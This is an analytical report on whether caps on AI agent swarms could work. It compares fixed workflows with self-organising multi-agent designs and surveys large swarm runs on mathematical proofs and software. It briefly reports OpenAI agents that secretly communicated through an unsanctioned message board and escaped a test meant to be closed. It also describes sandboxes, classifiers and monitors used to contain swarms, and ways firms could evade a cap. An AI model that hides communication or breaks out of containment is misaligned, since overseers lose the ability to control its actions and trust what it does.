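A cap of ten on model calls or contexts would ban the insurer's fixed workflow, the strictest design it could choose. A cap on loops would allow the workflow but ban the 4,000 separate agents, even though a reviewer can judge each of those without looking at the others. Counting only agents that can read each other's work comes closest to what people mean by a swarm, but this definition is the hardest to enforce because any shared file or web page can carry messages. In one of Davenport's examples, OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that were meant to work individually, so each would have counted as a group of one, but they found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board.

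A single long-running agent could evade the cap under every definition by acting as fraud specialist, then roof assessor, then accountant, keeping notes as it went. But this would be slow, because one agent has to do in sequence what a swarm does in parallel. The 1,000 agents in Anthropic's Fermat experiment took 28.7 hours. If they were all busy throughout and the work could be divided perfectly, nine agents would need about 133 days and a single agent more than three years. The cap would still constrain an insurer that wanted its storm claims settled by Friday. The single agent would also leave one chronological record, which would restore some of the oversight that the cap is meant to protect.

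Groups of agents that span several firms are harder to limit. If a hundred firms each run nine agents, and these bargain with other firms' agents, 900 agents are interacting even though every firm obeys the cap. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects something similar, where a few platforms govern their own agents tightly but nobody can settle disputes between platforms.

Model providers could enforce part of a cap through the interfaces that receive customers' requests. They can limit how many requests an account sends at once, and a provider's own harness can count the agents it starts. If a customer uses its own harness, though, the provider sees only the requests, and ten requests could come from ten cooperating agents or from ten unrelated people using a chatbot. The provider could look for shared text in the requests or require customers to declare what they are running.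 A firm determined to evade the cap could still split its agents between two providers, neither of which would see the whole group, or run a downloaded model on its own computers.

Amodei's plan would be easier to carry out, since its regulator would deal with a few developers instead of every firm that uses agents, but inspecting even those few is difficult. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that developers are not giving outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Inspectors enforcing a cap on agents would meet the same reluctance at thousands of companies.

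### What a common rule would cost

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn against slowing AI lightly because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They are writing about AI development, but the same concern applies to limiting swarms that do useful research. One reply is to exempt harmless work, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check, if the agents have no access to outside systems. That exemption depends on reliable containment, and the OpenAI agents in Davenport's example escaped from a test that was supposed to be closed.

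Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give as one test of good policy that a measure should target only development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. By that standard, a flat cap of ten agents is far too broad, because it covers a swarm that writes advertisements as well as one that controls payments. Supporters of the cap could answer that a simple number is easier to enforce than a judgement about each use, but the number is less simple than it looks, which weakens their answer.

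David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and start-ups can't. VandeHei and Allen quote his point that large developers can absorb fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, while makers of small custom models cannot. If the rules applied to every firm, fixed costs would take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. An annual audit bill of $2 million would be 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 40% for a start-up that earns $5 million.

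A threshold that exempts small developers would meet much of this objection, but it would leave out some risky models. A cap on agents would cost little to document but could still favour large companies. If a law allowed ten agents for every human supervisor, an insurer with 500 claims staff could run 5,000 agents, while a start-up with three people could run 30.

Sacks also doubts that developers need a law. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they thought it necessary. He argued that their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, that customers already punish unpredictable models, and that product liability gives developers a selfish reason for caution. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult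 without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he wants regulation in addition to liability.

Sacks's argument is stronger for the two leading developers than for the firms that use their models, because two companies can watch each other far more easily than thousands of insurers, software companies and roofing firms can.

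A rule binding every firm would also have to bind firms in other countries. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), so its government may not agree to a common rule. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Limits on services could work like the market-access rule. A foreign trader who uses a broker to trade on a US exchange has to accept that broker's checks. A US state could similarly apply its rules to anyone who settles claims on houses there, wherever the agents run. This wouldn't work for products that don't show how they were made. Buyers can't tell from a finished program whether nine agents or nine thousand wrote it, so a firm could buy one made in a country without a cap.

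A binding US law also faces a likely veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, and 290 in the House, where they will have at least 250. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, have better prospects.

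Some researchers would put more effort into defences that don't depend on stopping every firm. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. For the insurer's customers, resilience could mean a quick appeal to a person who can correct an unfair payment, which would help no matter how many agents had handled the claim.

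Supporters of common rules can accept all of this and still want a limit. An appeal can correct a low payment, but it can't undo every kind of harm, and it helps only people who know that something went wrong. Organisations that are generally slow to change may also drop a delegation ban quickly.

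## How much performance fixed workflows give up in controlled comparisons

The pressure to drop a limit depends on how much better agents work without it. In the earlier hypothetical example, the swarm settled 90% of claims correctly and the constrained design 80%. Researchers who have compared agent designs side by side have not found a consistent loss from fixing the structure in advance. In several experiments, the fixed design did better or cost less. But most of the experiments also changed the number of agents, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

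### Six multi-agent designs against one agent

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent. All used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same scoring, and each attempted 3,302 tasks three times. The tasks came from ten benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in mathematics, reasoning, reading, programming and following instructions. The single agent chose its own steps and could ask a helper to search the web. In five of the six multi-agent designs, people had fixed the agents' roles and rules of communication in advance. The sixth, EvoAgent, uses an evolutionary search to improve its agents' instructions.

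| Design | Tasks correct | Tokens per task | Tokens per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 37,700 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 30,900 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 137,500 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 44,200 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 12,500 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 11,300 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 17,100 |

The designs with fixed roles scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points below the single agent. But Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many tokens, so they might still suit a firm with simple, low-value tasks.

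EvoAgent scored three points higher but used 27% more tokens. Each extra correct answer therefore took about 207,000 tokens, nearly seven times what the single agent used per correct answer. At the Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, that many tokens would cost between $1.66 and $8.29, depending on how many are input and how many are output. An insurer that earns $20 from a correctly settled claim would pay that. But nearly two-thirds of EvoAgent's lead comes from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and without it the lead shrinks to 1.2 points.

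The averages also hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval, whose agents discuss each answer in assigned roles, followed detailed instructions correctly 85% of the time, against 63% for the single agent. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 4% right, against 49% for the single agent. Records from one ChatEval run on school mathematics suggest that discussion can make answers worse. Among 371 problems, 36 answers went from correct at first to wrong at the end, and only 6 went from wrong to correct.

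The ranking changed again on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Using GPT-4.1, Jarvis, which always plans, chooses models, carries out the tasks and then writes the answer, got 47% right. The single agent got 38% right and used more tokens. But when Fu and colleagues switched to the open model Qwen3-32B, Jarvis got 26% right and the single agent 31%. These are single runs, so some of the change may be due to chance.

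Fu and colleagues also tested Claude Code on GAIA, with GPT-4.1 as its model. Claude Code creates agents and assigns them roles as it works, so it had the most freedom of any design in the study. It got 67% right with less than a sixth of the tokens Jarvis used. They treat this result as a case study because Claude Code ran in a different harness with different limits. A better harness could account for the whole gap.

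### How the task changes the result

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that work under a lead, agents that discuss the task as equals, and agents that work under a lead but also talk to each other. They tested 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. Every design had the same total number of rounds, so a lone agent got more rounds than each member of a team.

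| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Common business tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents, since one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. The share of correct answers rose from 35% for a lone agent to 63% for a team with a lead. Planning in Minecraft is hard to split usefully. A lone agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team with a lead assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although only the crafting needed doing, and used up its rounds sending messages.

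Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The insurer's constrained design, at 80%, is far above that level. The business tasks were an exception, since a lone agent completed 63% of them and a team of equals still did slightly better. The samples for software repair and command-line work had only 20 tasks per combination, so a single task could move a result by five percentage points.

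Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplify errors 17 times, compared with about 4 times for a team with a lead. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Measured by failed tasks, the teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a lone agent.

The comparison between a team of equal agents and a team with a lead agent is more relevant to the dispute about control. The team of equals did better on web research, business tasks and planning, and a little worse on financial analysis. But the researchers assigned both structures, so neither team chose its own.

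### One model in every role

Many teams consist of several copies of one model with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the copies need to be separate by having one model play every role in multi-agent workflows, in turn, within a single conversation. The steps and their order stayed the same.

Running a workflow in one conversation instead of with separate agents made little difference to accuracy. With the small model GPT-4o mini, workflows designed by a program called AFlow averaged 78.9% across six benchmarks with separate agents and 77.7% in one conversation. Workflows designed by the researchers' own program, OneFlow, averaged about 79% either way. Using one conversation cut the estimated cost of the AFlow workflows by 35% and of the OneFlow workflows by 20%, because the model doesn't have to process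 the same text again for each agent.

Those savings assume ideal reuse of text that the model has already processed. In timed runs on an open model, the AFlow workflow took about as long as before and the OneFlow workflow took slightly longer.

Xu and colleagues also give a short proof that if each step sends the same model the same instructions and history, the possible answers have the same probabilities whether or not anyone calls the roles separate agents. Real teams often don't meet this condition, because each agent sees only part of the history. Still, the experiment suggests that a delegation ban reduces performance only slightly when people know the steps in advance, since one agent can carry them all out.

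Adding agents to a fixed kind of team can also stop helping. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications in groups of different sizes. Tokens per agent fell until a group had about eight agents, and then rose. Eight agents can still use more tokens in total than one, since eight that use 90,000 each use 720,000 together, compared with 300,000 for a single agent that uses that many.

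### Fixed stages against an agent that chooses its steps

Two engineering experiments come closer to the insurer's choice, because each compared a planned sequence of stages with an agent that worked out its own sequence.

*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested models on six scheduling problems, such as planning a shift on a bottling line. The models had to write a program that finds the best schedule. In the multi-agent version, one agent wrote out the mathematics, and another turned it into code using software documentation. People had fixed these two stages and their order, so the design is largely a fixed workflow, although the coding agent chose its own steps within its stage. The paper compared this design with a single agent that did both jobs and with one direct call to a model. Each design had 54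 runs, spread over three models.

| Design | Correct programs | Tokens per run | Tokens per correct program | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct call | 14.8% | 12,000 | 81,000 | 142 seconds |
| Single agent | 33.3% | 440,000 | 1.32 million | 258 seconds |
| Two fixed stages | 59.3% | 730,000 | 1.23 million | 370 seconds |

The two-stage design used 66% more tokens than the single agent, but slightly fewer per correct program. Its advantage came from the coding, since both designs had the mathematics right in 78% of runs once the researchers had corrected coding mistakes. All three models did best with two stages. On the hardest problem, a warehouse with two picking robots, neither design produced a correct program.

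In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) had agents build a model that predicts the point at which a nuclear fuel rod stops transferring heat properly. In one system, a supervisor followed a set sequence and called on other agents to write and repair each program. In the other, a single agent reasoned its way through the job. Both systems completed all ten of their trials, with almost identical average prediction errors. The structured system used an average of 11,287 tokens, 68% fewer than the single agent's 35,311. The saving in money may differ, because the structured system used OpenAI's o3 as its supervisor and GPT-4.1 for the other agents.

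Using fixed stages did not reduce performance in these two experiments. But engineers already knew what the stages should be, because anyone who schedules a factory works out the problem before coding it. A fixed workflow should lose the most performance on work that has no known order of stages, like the warehouse dispute.

A firm can also restrict an agent by giving it a more detailed brief. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, gave a GPT-4o agent 12 office tasks, each with a short brief and a detailed one that specified where to find files and how to format the results. The detailed briefs raised the share of checkpoints passed from 49% to 69% and the number of completed tasks from two to four. The average cost of a run fell from 13.7 to 12.4 cents, and the cost per completed task fell from 82 to 37 cents. Performance didn't improve on tasks that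 involved messaging colleagues or using several office systems. The agent chose its own steps under both briefs, so the gain came from better information.

### Changing only who sets the structure

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares human-written workflows with an agent that has the same tools but must decide the order of steps itself. Both used the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on tasks that included planning trips and meetings. The fixed workflows were fast and effective, while the free agent needed more computation. The paper calls this extra computation an "agentic tax". It is the reverse of the alignment tax because it comes from giving the agent more freedom.

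*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared eight sets of rules for how agents work together, using 25,000 tasks, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Groups did best when agents took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles. This mixture scored 14% higher than central coordination and 44% higher than full autonomy, so full autonomy scored about 21% lower than central coordination. Despite the paper's title, its results favour keeping part of the structure.

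An insurer could copy the mixture by having five agents take turns on each claim and letting each decide what the claim still needs. One might phone the roofer, which the original five steps don't allow. The insurer would still know how many turns a claim takes but could no longer promise that every claim gets a fraud check.

Dochkina also found that less capable models do better with rigid structure, while more capable ones can benefit from autonomy. This supports the competition view, because a limit that improves results now may reduce them as models become more capable.

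*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) compared ways of repairing research code until it reproduced a study's results. With the same model, Qwen3-Coder, two coding agents that had more freedom succeeded more often than a workflow that sent the model prepared prompts. But some of the agents' advantage probably came from also being able to interact with the code as they worked, and an insurer could give similar tools to a model inside a fixed step.

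### Strong planners with cheaper workers

Anthropic's best-known comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 with a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. If the maximum score was 100%, Opus 4 alone scored at most 53%, which left a lot of room for improvement. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many.

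The extra tokens may explain most of the gain. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. It also found that moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, so the size of the gain in 2025 is a poor guide to the gain with current models.

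By July 2026, Anthropic was recommending teams of models as a way to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes two ways to combine the expensive Fable 5 with the cheaper Sonnet 5. When Fable 5 planned the work and delegated it to Sonnet 5 agents, the team reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. When Sonnet 5 did the work and called Fable 5 for advice about once per task, the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, at 63% of the cost.

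Suppose the planner figures also held for insurance claims, and Fable 5 alone settled 80% of them correctly. The team would settle 76.8% correctly, which would lose the insurer 64 cents a claim if each correct settlement is worth $20, but it would save 54% of the running cost. The team would therefore be the better choice if Fable 5 alone cost more than about $1.19 a claim.

A delegation ban would rule out the planner, which in this case could cost money without improving accuracy much. A fixed workflow could save some of the same money if its code sent easy steps to the cheap model. The saving also depends on the price gap between models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1. Unless cheaper models fall in price too, firms will save less by using them as workers.

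### Which variable each comparison tests

| Comparison | Does the number of agents change? | Does who sets the structure change? | What else changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | How much history each role sees | Similar accuracy, lower estimated cost in one conversation |
| *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* | Yes | No | Total tokens | Fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents |
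| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | Who communicates with whom | From +81% to −70% for teams |
| Anthropic, research system | Yes | No | Tokens and the subagents' model | +90.2% for the team |
| The Decoder, planner and workers | Yes | No | The workers' model | 96% of performance at 46% of cost |
| Fu and colleagues, ten benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Tokens | From +3.1 to −8.8 points for teams |
| Fu and colleagues, Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Harness and limits | +20 points over the best fixed design |
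| Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Tokens | +26 points for two fixed stages |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Tokens and possibly models | Similar error, 68% fewer tokens with structure |
| *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* | No | Yes | Interaction with the code | More successes for free agents |
| *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* | No | Yes | Little | Fixed workflows effective and cheaper |
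| Dochkina | No | Yes | Little | Best results with a fixed order and free roles |
| Milsom | No | No | Detail in the brief | +20 points for detailed briefs |

Only two of these 13 comparisons come close to isolating the effect of who sets the structure, which is the point of disagreement between people who expect limits to disappear and people who expect them to last. Both favour some fixed structure. Two comparisons are too few to settle the question, since changing only the task turned Kim and colleagues' large gain into a large loss.

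### What equal budgets change

A design can score higher because it is better organised or because it uses more computation. Fu and colleagues limited the steps in each run of the underlying agent but let each design choose the number of runs. As a result, ChatEval used over four times as many tokens as the single agent. Kim and colleagues equalised the total number of rounds, which prevents a team from scoring higher just by working longer but leaves each member fewer rounds to finish its part.

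In the earlier example, the constrained design costs $0.50 a claim and the swarm costs $2.50. For the price of one swarm run, the insurer could run the constrained design five times and accept the answer that at least three runs agree on. If each run has an independent 80% chance of being right, this raises the success rate to 94%, above the swarm's 90%.

Now suppose half of the constrained design's failures are claims it can never settle, because they need a step it doesn't have. Five runs then succeed on only 89% of claims, about the same as the swarm. When budgets are equal, the swarm no longer benefits from having more attempts, so any advantage it still has comes from doing something the fixed workflow can't do.

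Runs that use the same number of tokens can also cost different amounts. In the scheduling experiment, 96% of the agents' tokens were input, much of it repeated. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million new input tokens but $0.20 per million read from a cache of recently processed text. The 700,000 input tokens of an average two-stage run would cost $5.61 at the full price and $0.14 if all of them came from the cache.

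*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends budgeting for human attention as well as tokens and computing time. At $40 an hour, an employee who spends two minutes approving a letter costs the insurer $1.33, more than twice the $0.50 cost of running the constrained design. A swarm that settled claims well enough to need fewer approvals could save money even if it used more tokens. The paper also warns against removing sensible checks or caching from the older design to make the new one look better.

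Firms can give different designs different budgets. An insurer might spend $2.50 on a swarm for a $200 dispute and 50 cents on a workflow for a $20 claim. Researchers can use a comparison at one budget to explain why a design did better, but not to identify the best design for a firm that can spend more or less. They would therefore help firms most by testing each design at several budgets.

### A test that would settle the question

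The decisive experiment would compare a fixed workflow with a group of agents that chooses its own structure, using the same model, tools and budget on real business tasks. To separate the effect of structure from the effect of the number of agents, it would need to test both one agent and many agents, each with a fixed structure and with a structure they choose themselves.

Testing on real tasks matters because researchers invented the fixed designs in many experiments, while firms built theirs around existing processes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of the 20 deployed systems it studied used structured workflows. One always looks up a customer's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, much like the imaginary insurer. A firm like this could rerun closed cases whose correct outcomes it already knows, without putting customers at risk.

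About 200 claims for each design would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. If the rates were 95% and 97%, the firm would need about 1,500 claims for each design for the same chance. Neither sample would be large enough to compare rare, serious failures, so the experiment could settle which design performs better but not which does more harm.

Somebody would then have to repeat it with each new generation of models. If the lead of groups that choose their own structure kept growing at the same budget, that would supply the missing evidence for the competition view. If the lead stayed near zero on routine claims, the insurer could keep its five steps with little loss of performance and reserve freer groups for warehouse disputes. Anthropic's *Partner Series* teaches companies to build tests that are based on their own tasks and remain useful when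 they change models. So some firms may already have much of this evidence, but they have little reason to publish it where competitors can read it.

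## What large self-organising swarms have achieved, and at what cost

The evidence on swarms of hundreds or thousands of agents is much less controlled than the small comparisons. It comes mainly from the companies that build the swarms, and much of it is from single runs at very ambitious tasks. The model, budget or tools usually changed too, so it is hard to tell how much of each success came from the agents' freedom to organise themselves.

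### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long. Before a computer can check the proof, someone has to rewrite it in a language such as Lean and spell out every step that a human reader would fill in. Mathematicians expected this to take years.

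Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete formal proof of the theorem, which the company released in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University had designed for this kind of work. Prove2Me kept a graph linking every statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent could look up what was ready to work on. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the theorem itself.

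Prove2Me also kept each proof in its own file. This let agents work at the same time without overwriting each other, but they often proved the same thing more than once. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's own assessment that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat another one word for word. One basic lemma (a minor supporting result) appears in over 300 files. Repetition doesn't make a proof wrong, and two independent checking programs accepted the entire proof.

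The second run, the 1,000-agent experiment described earlier, did not use Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with ordinary programming tools, a shared database and no researcher directing them. The lead agent built coordination tables, then changed its plans as results came in. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* reports that the team had proved 3 of its 60 statements after about 27 minutes. The lead shelved 47 that its helpers considered too hard for the time available and put nearly all the agents on the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. The team finished the hardest statement 28.4 hours into the run, although one agent had earlier put the chance of completing it below 1%.

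| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal, comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination system | Prove2Me, which people built | Database tables, which the lead agent built |
| Starting material | The theorem and public Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |
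| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Rough price of the output | $300,000 | $80,000 |

The last row uses an output price of $50 per million tokens for the first run, the Fable 5 rate given in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), and $40 for the second, the Fable 5.2 rate. It leaves out the cost of everything the agents read. If input made up 96% of the tokens, as in the scheduling experiment, the agents in the second run read about 48 billion tokens. That would cost about $10,000 if all of it came from the cache and $384,000 if none did. Rereading can be a large part of such bills. When Anthropic cut the price of cache reads for Fable 5.1, it estimated savings of up to about 45% on highly agentic work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

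The second team's agents organised themselves and finished nine times faster than the first team, which used a platform designed by specialists, with a third of the output. This doesn't show that self-organisation works better, because the second team also had a better model and started much further along. On a benchmark based on the same theorem, thezvi reports, the largest teams scored 35% with Fable 5.2, up from 21% with the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic also gave the second team 59 intermediate milestones, and the 47 lemmas came from the first run. The first team had to write its own intermediate statements and weed out several that were false.

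The second team did not organise itself entirely either, since Anthropic told the lead to divide the problem and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. A clean test would give two teams the same model and starting material, and let only one use Prove2Me.

Even so, the second run is good evidence that models now need less help with coordination. Claude agents had failed at this job without a platform built by people, but a few months later the lead agent built a substitute in ten minutes. Epoch AI predicted roughly this in 2025. But the run is weak evidence against fixed workflows, because neither team used one. Agents on Prove2Me also chose what to prove next, and nobody could have listed the 2,418 subtasks of the hardest statement beforehand.

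Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well because Lean rejects every wrong proof, so an agent with a bad idea wastes tokens but can't spoil the result. The insurer has no similar program to check whether a payment for a roof was fair.

Anthropic imposed little organisation on the agents but strictly controlled what they could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access, and could reach the model, the shared code and the database only through a gateway. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions.

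Part of this isolation was useful anyway. When Martin's team ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Isolation is also easy in mathematics, because the work needs nothing from outside. But an insurer's swarm would have to write to roofers and customers, so somebody would have to decide what the gateway lets through.

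### Cursor's swarm and the rules that improved it

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, compared an older and a newer version of its agent swarm, using the same models in both (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Each version tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then measured how many queries each result answered correctly in a test suite the agents didn't know about.

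In both versions, planner agents split the goal into pieces and worker agents carry them out. The old swarm had trouble when hundreds of agents changed the same program at once, so Cursor added rules and tools to handle these conflicts.

| What went wrong | What Cursor added |
| --- | --- |
| Two planners built the same thing in different ways | Planners must make design decisions themselves, and no two branches of the work may decide the same question |
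| Planners kept undoing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision must refer to them |
| Workers overwrote each other's edits | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Popular files became too large | Workers flag the file, and an outside agent splits it while the system blocks new changes |
| Agents avoided changing core code | An agent may break core code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why |
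| Small mistakes accumulated | Several reviewers check the work, each with different information |

After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm produced 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace. Most of this work was probably wasted. The old swarm ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old swarm, 1,173 agents edited the same file.

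All the new swarm's runs eventually passed every test. So did the old swarm when Claude Fable 5 did the planning, but its program was 64,305 lines long, compared with 9,908 for the new swarm's. That difference would matter to someone maintaining or auditing the program, though the test score doesn't show it.

These rules set who may decide a question and what happens when two agents conflict. They don't make the swarm a fixed workflow, because the planners still choose the pieces of work, their order and how far to divide them. An insurer could use similar rules in its swarm. For example, if agents had to record every decision that affects other claims, staff could at least find the rule about the roofing firm's invoices. But Cursor introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one helped. Lin suspects that the stacked reviews helped a lot.

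The cost depended mostly on which model did the routine work. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, a run cost $10,565, of which the workers accounted for $9,373. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, a run cost $1,339, of which the workers accounted for $411. Cursor had also wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol but gave up after it produced runaway spirals that none of the other models did.

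The experiment did not formally compare swarms with a lone agent, which is the comparison that matters most for a delegation ban. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusion about their quality. A lone agent might have passed every test given a few more days.

Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. More than 1,000 agents later built a prototype operating system in eight days, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*. Both results are impressive, but again they don't show what a firm would lose by using one agent.

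### Software flaws and a bad computer game

Anthropic's August tests included a simpler alternative to a swarm in the search for software flaws. In the swarm, 45 agents received identical instructions, a forum and 15 open-source projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the alternative, agents worked independently, and each searched its own section of code.

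The swarm used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, or about 102,000 per flaw, while the independent agents used 6.5 million to find 21, or about 310,000 per flaw. But about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code. Dividing all its tokens by the number of flaws in the core code gives about 200,000 per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' figure. A firm could get some of the swarm's advantage by assigning independent agents to more of the code.

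The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. It concentrated on places where flaws were easy to find, whereas a fixed assignment guarantees that an agent looks at every listed section. A firm that wants to catch as many flaws as possible should use both methods. The model also mattered a great deal. A coordinating swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, while a coordinating swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266.

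Agents find it harder to cooperate when their work has to fit together. In Anthropic's game-building test, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game. The games were so bad that the test could hardly have revealed a benefit from prescribing a structure. The agents' use of each other's work is more informative. With older models, the share of proposed changes accepted into the shared program fell steeply as groups grew. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem by each working almost entirely in their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while doing real work on shared files.

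Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. In an early version of the test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things individually, more than half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. A hundred agents therefore make fewer than a hundred independent attempts. The same problem weakens the earlier calculation in which five runs of the constrained design vote on a claim, because copies of a model may give the same wrong answer.

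Groups can also fail to use what one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the evidence all four shared pointed to the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17% to 36%. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a related study from Emory and Stanford universities. Teams of agents did worse than their most capable member, even when they knew who it was, because they averaged that member's opinion with everyone else's. The problem was worse in larger teams.

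### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest swarm so far worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen. About 10,000 of them worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion output tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

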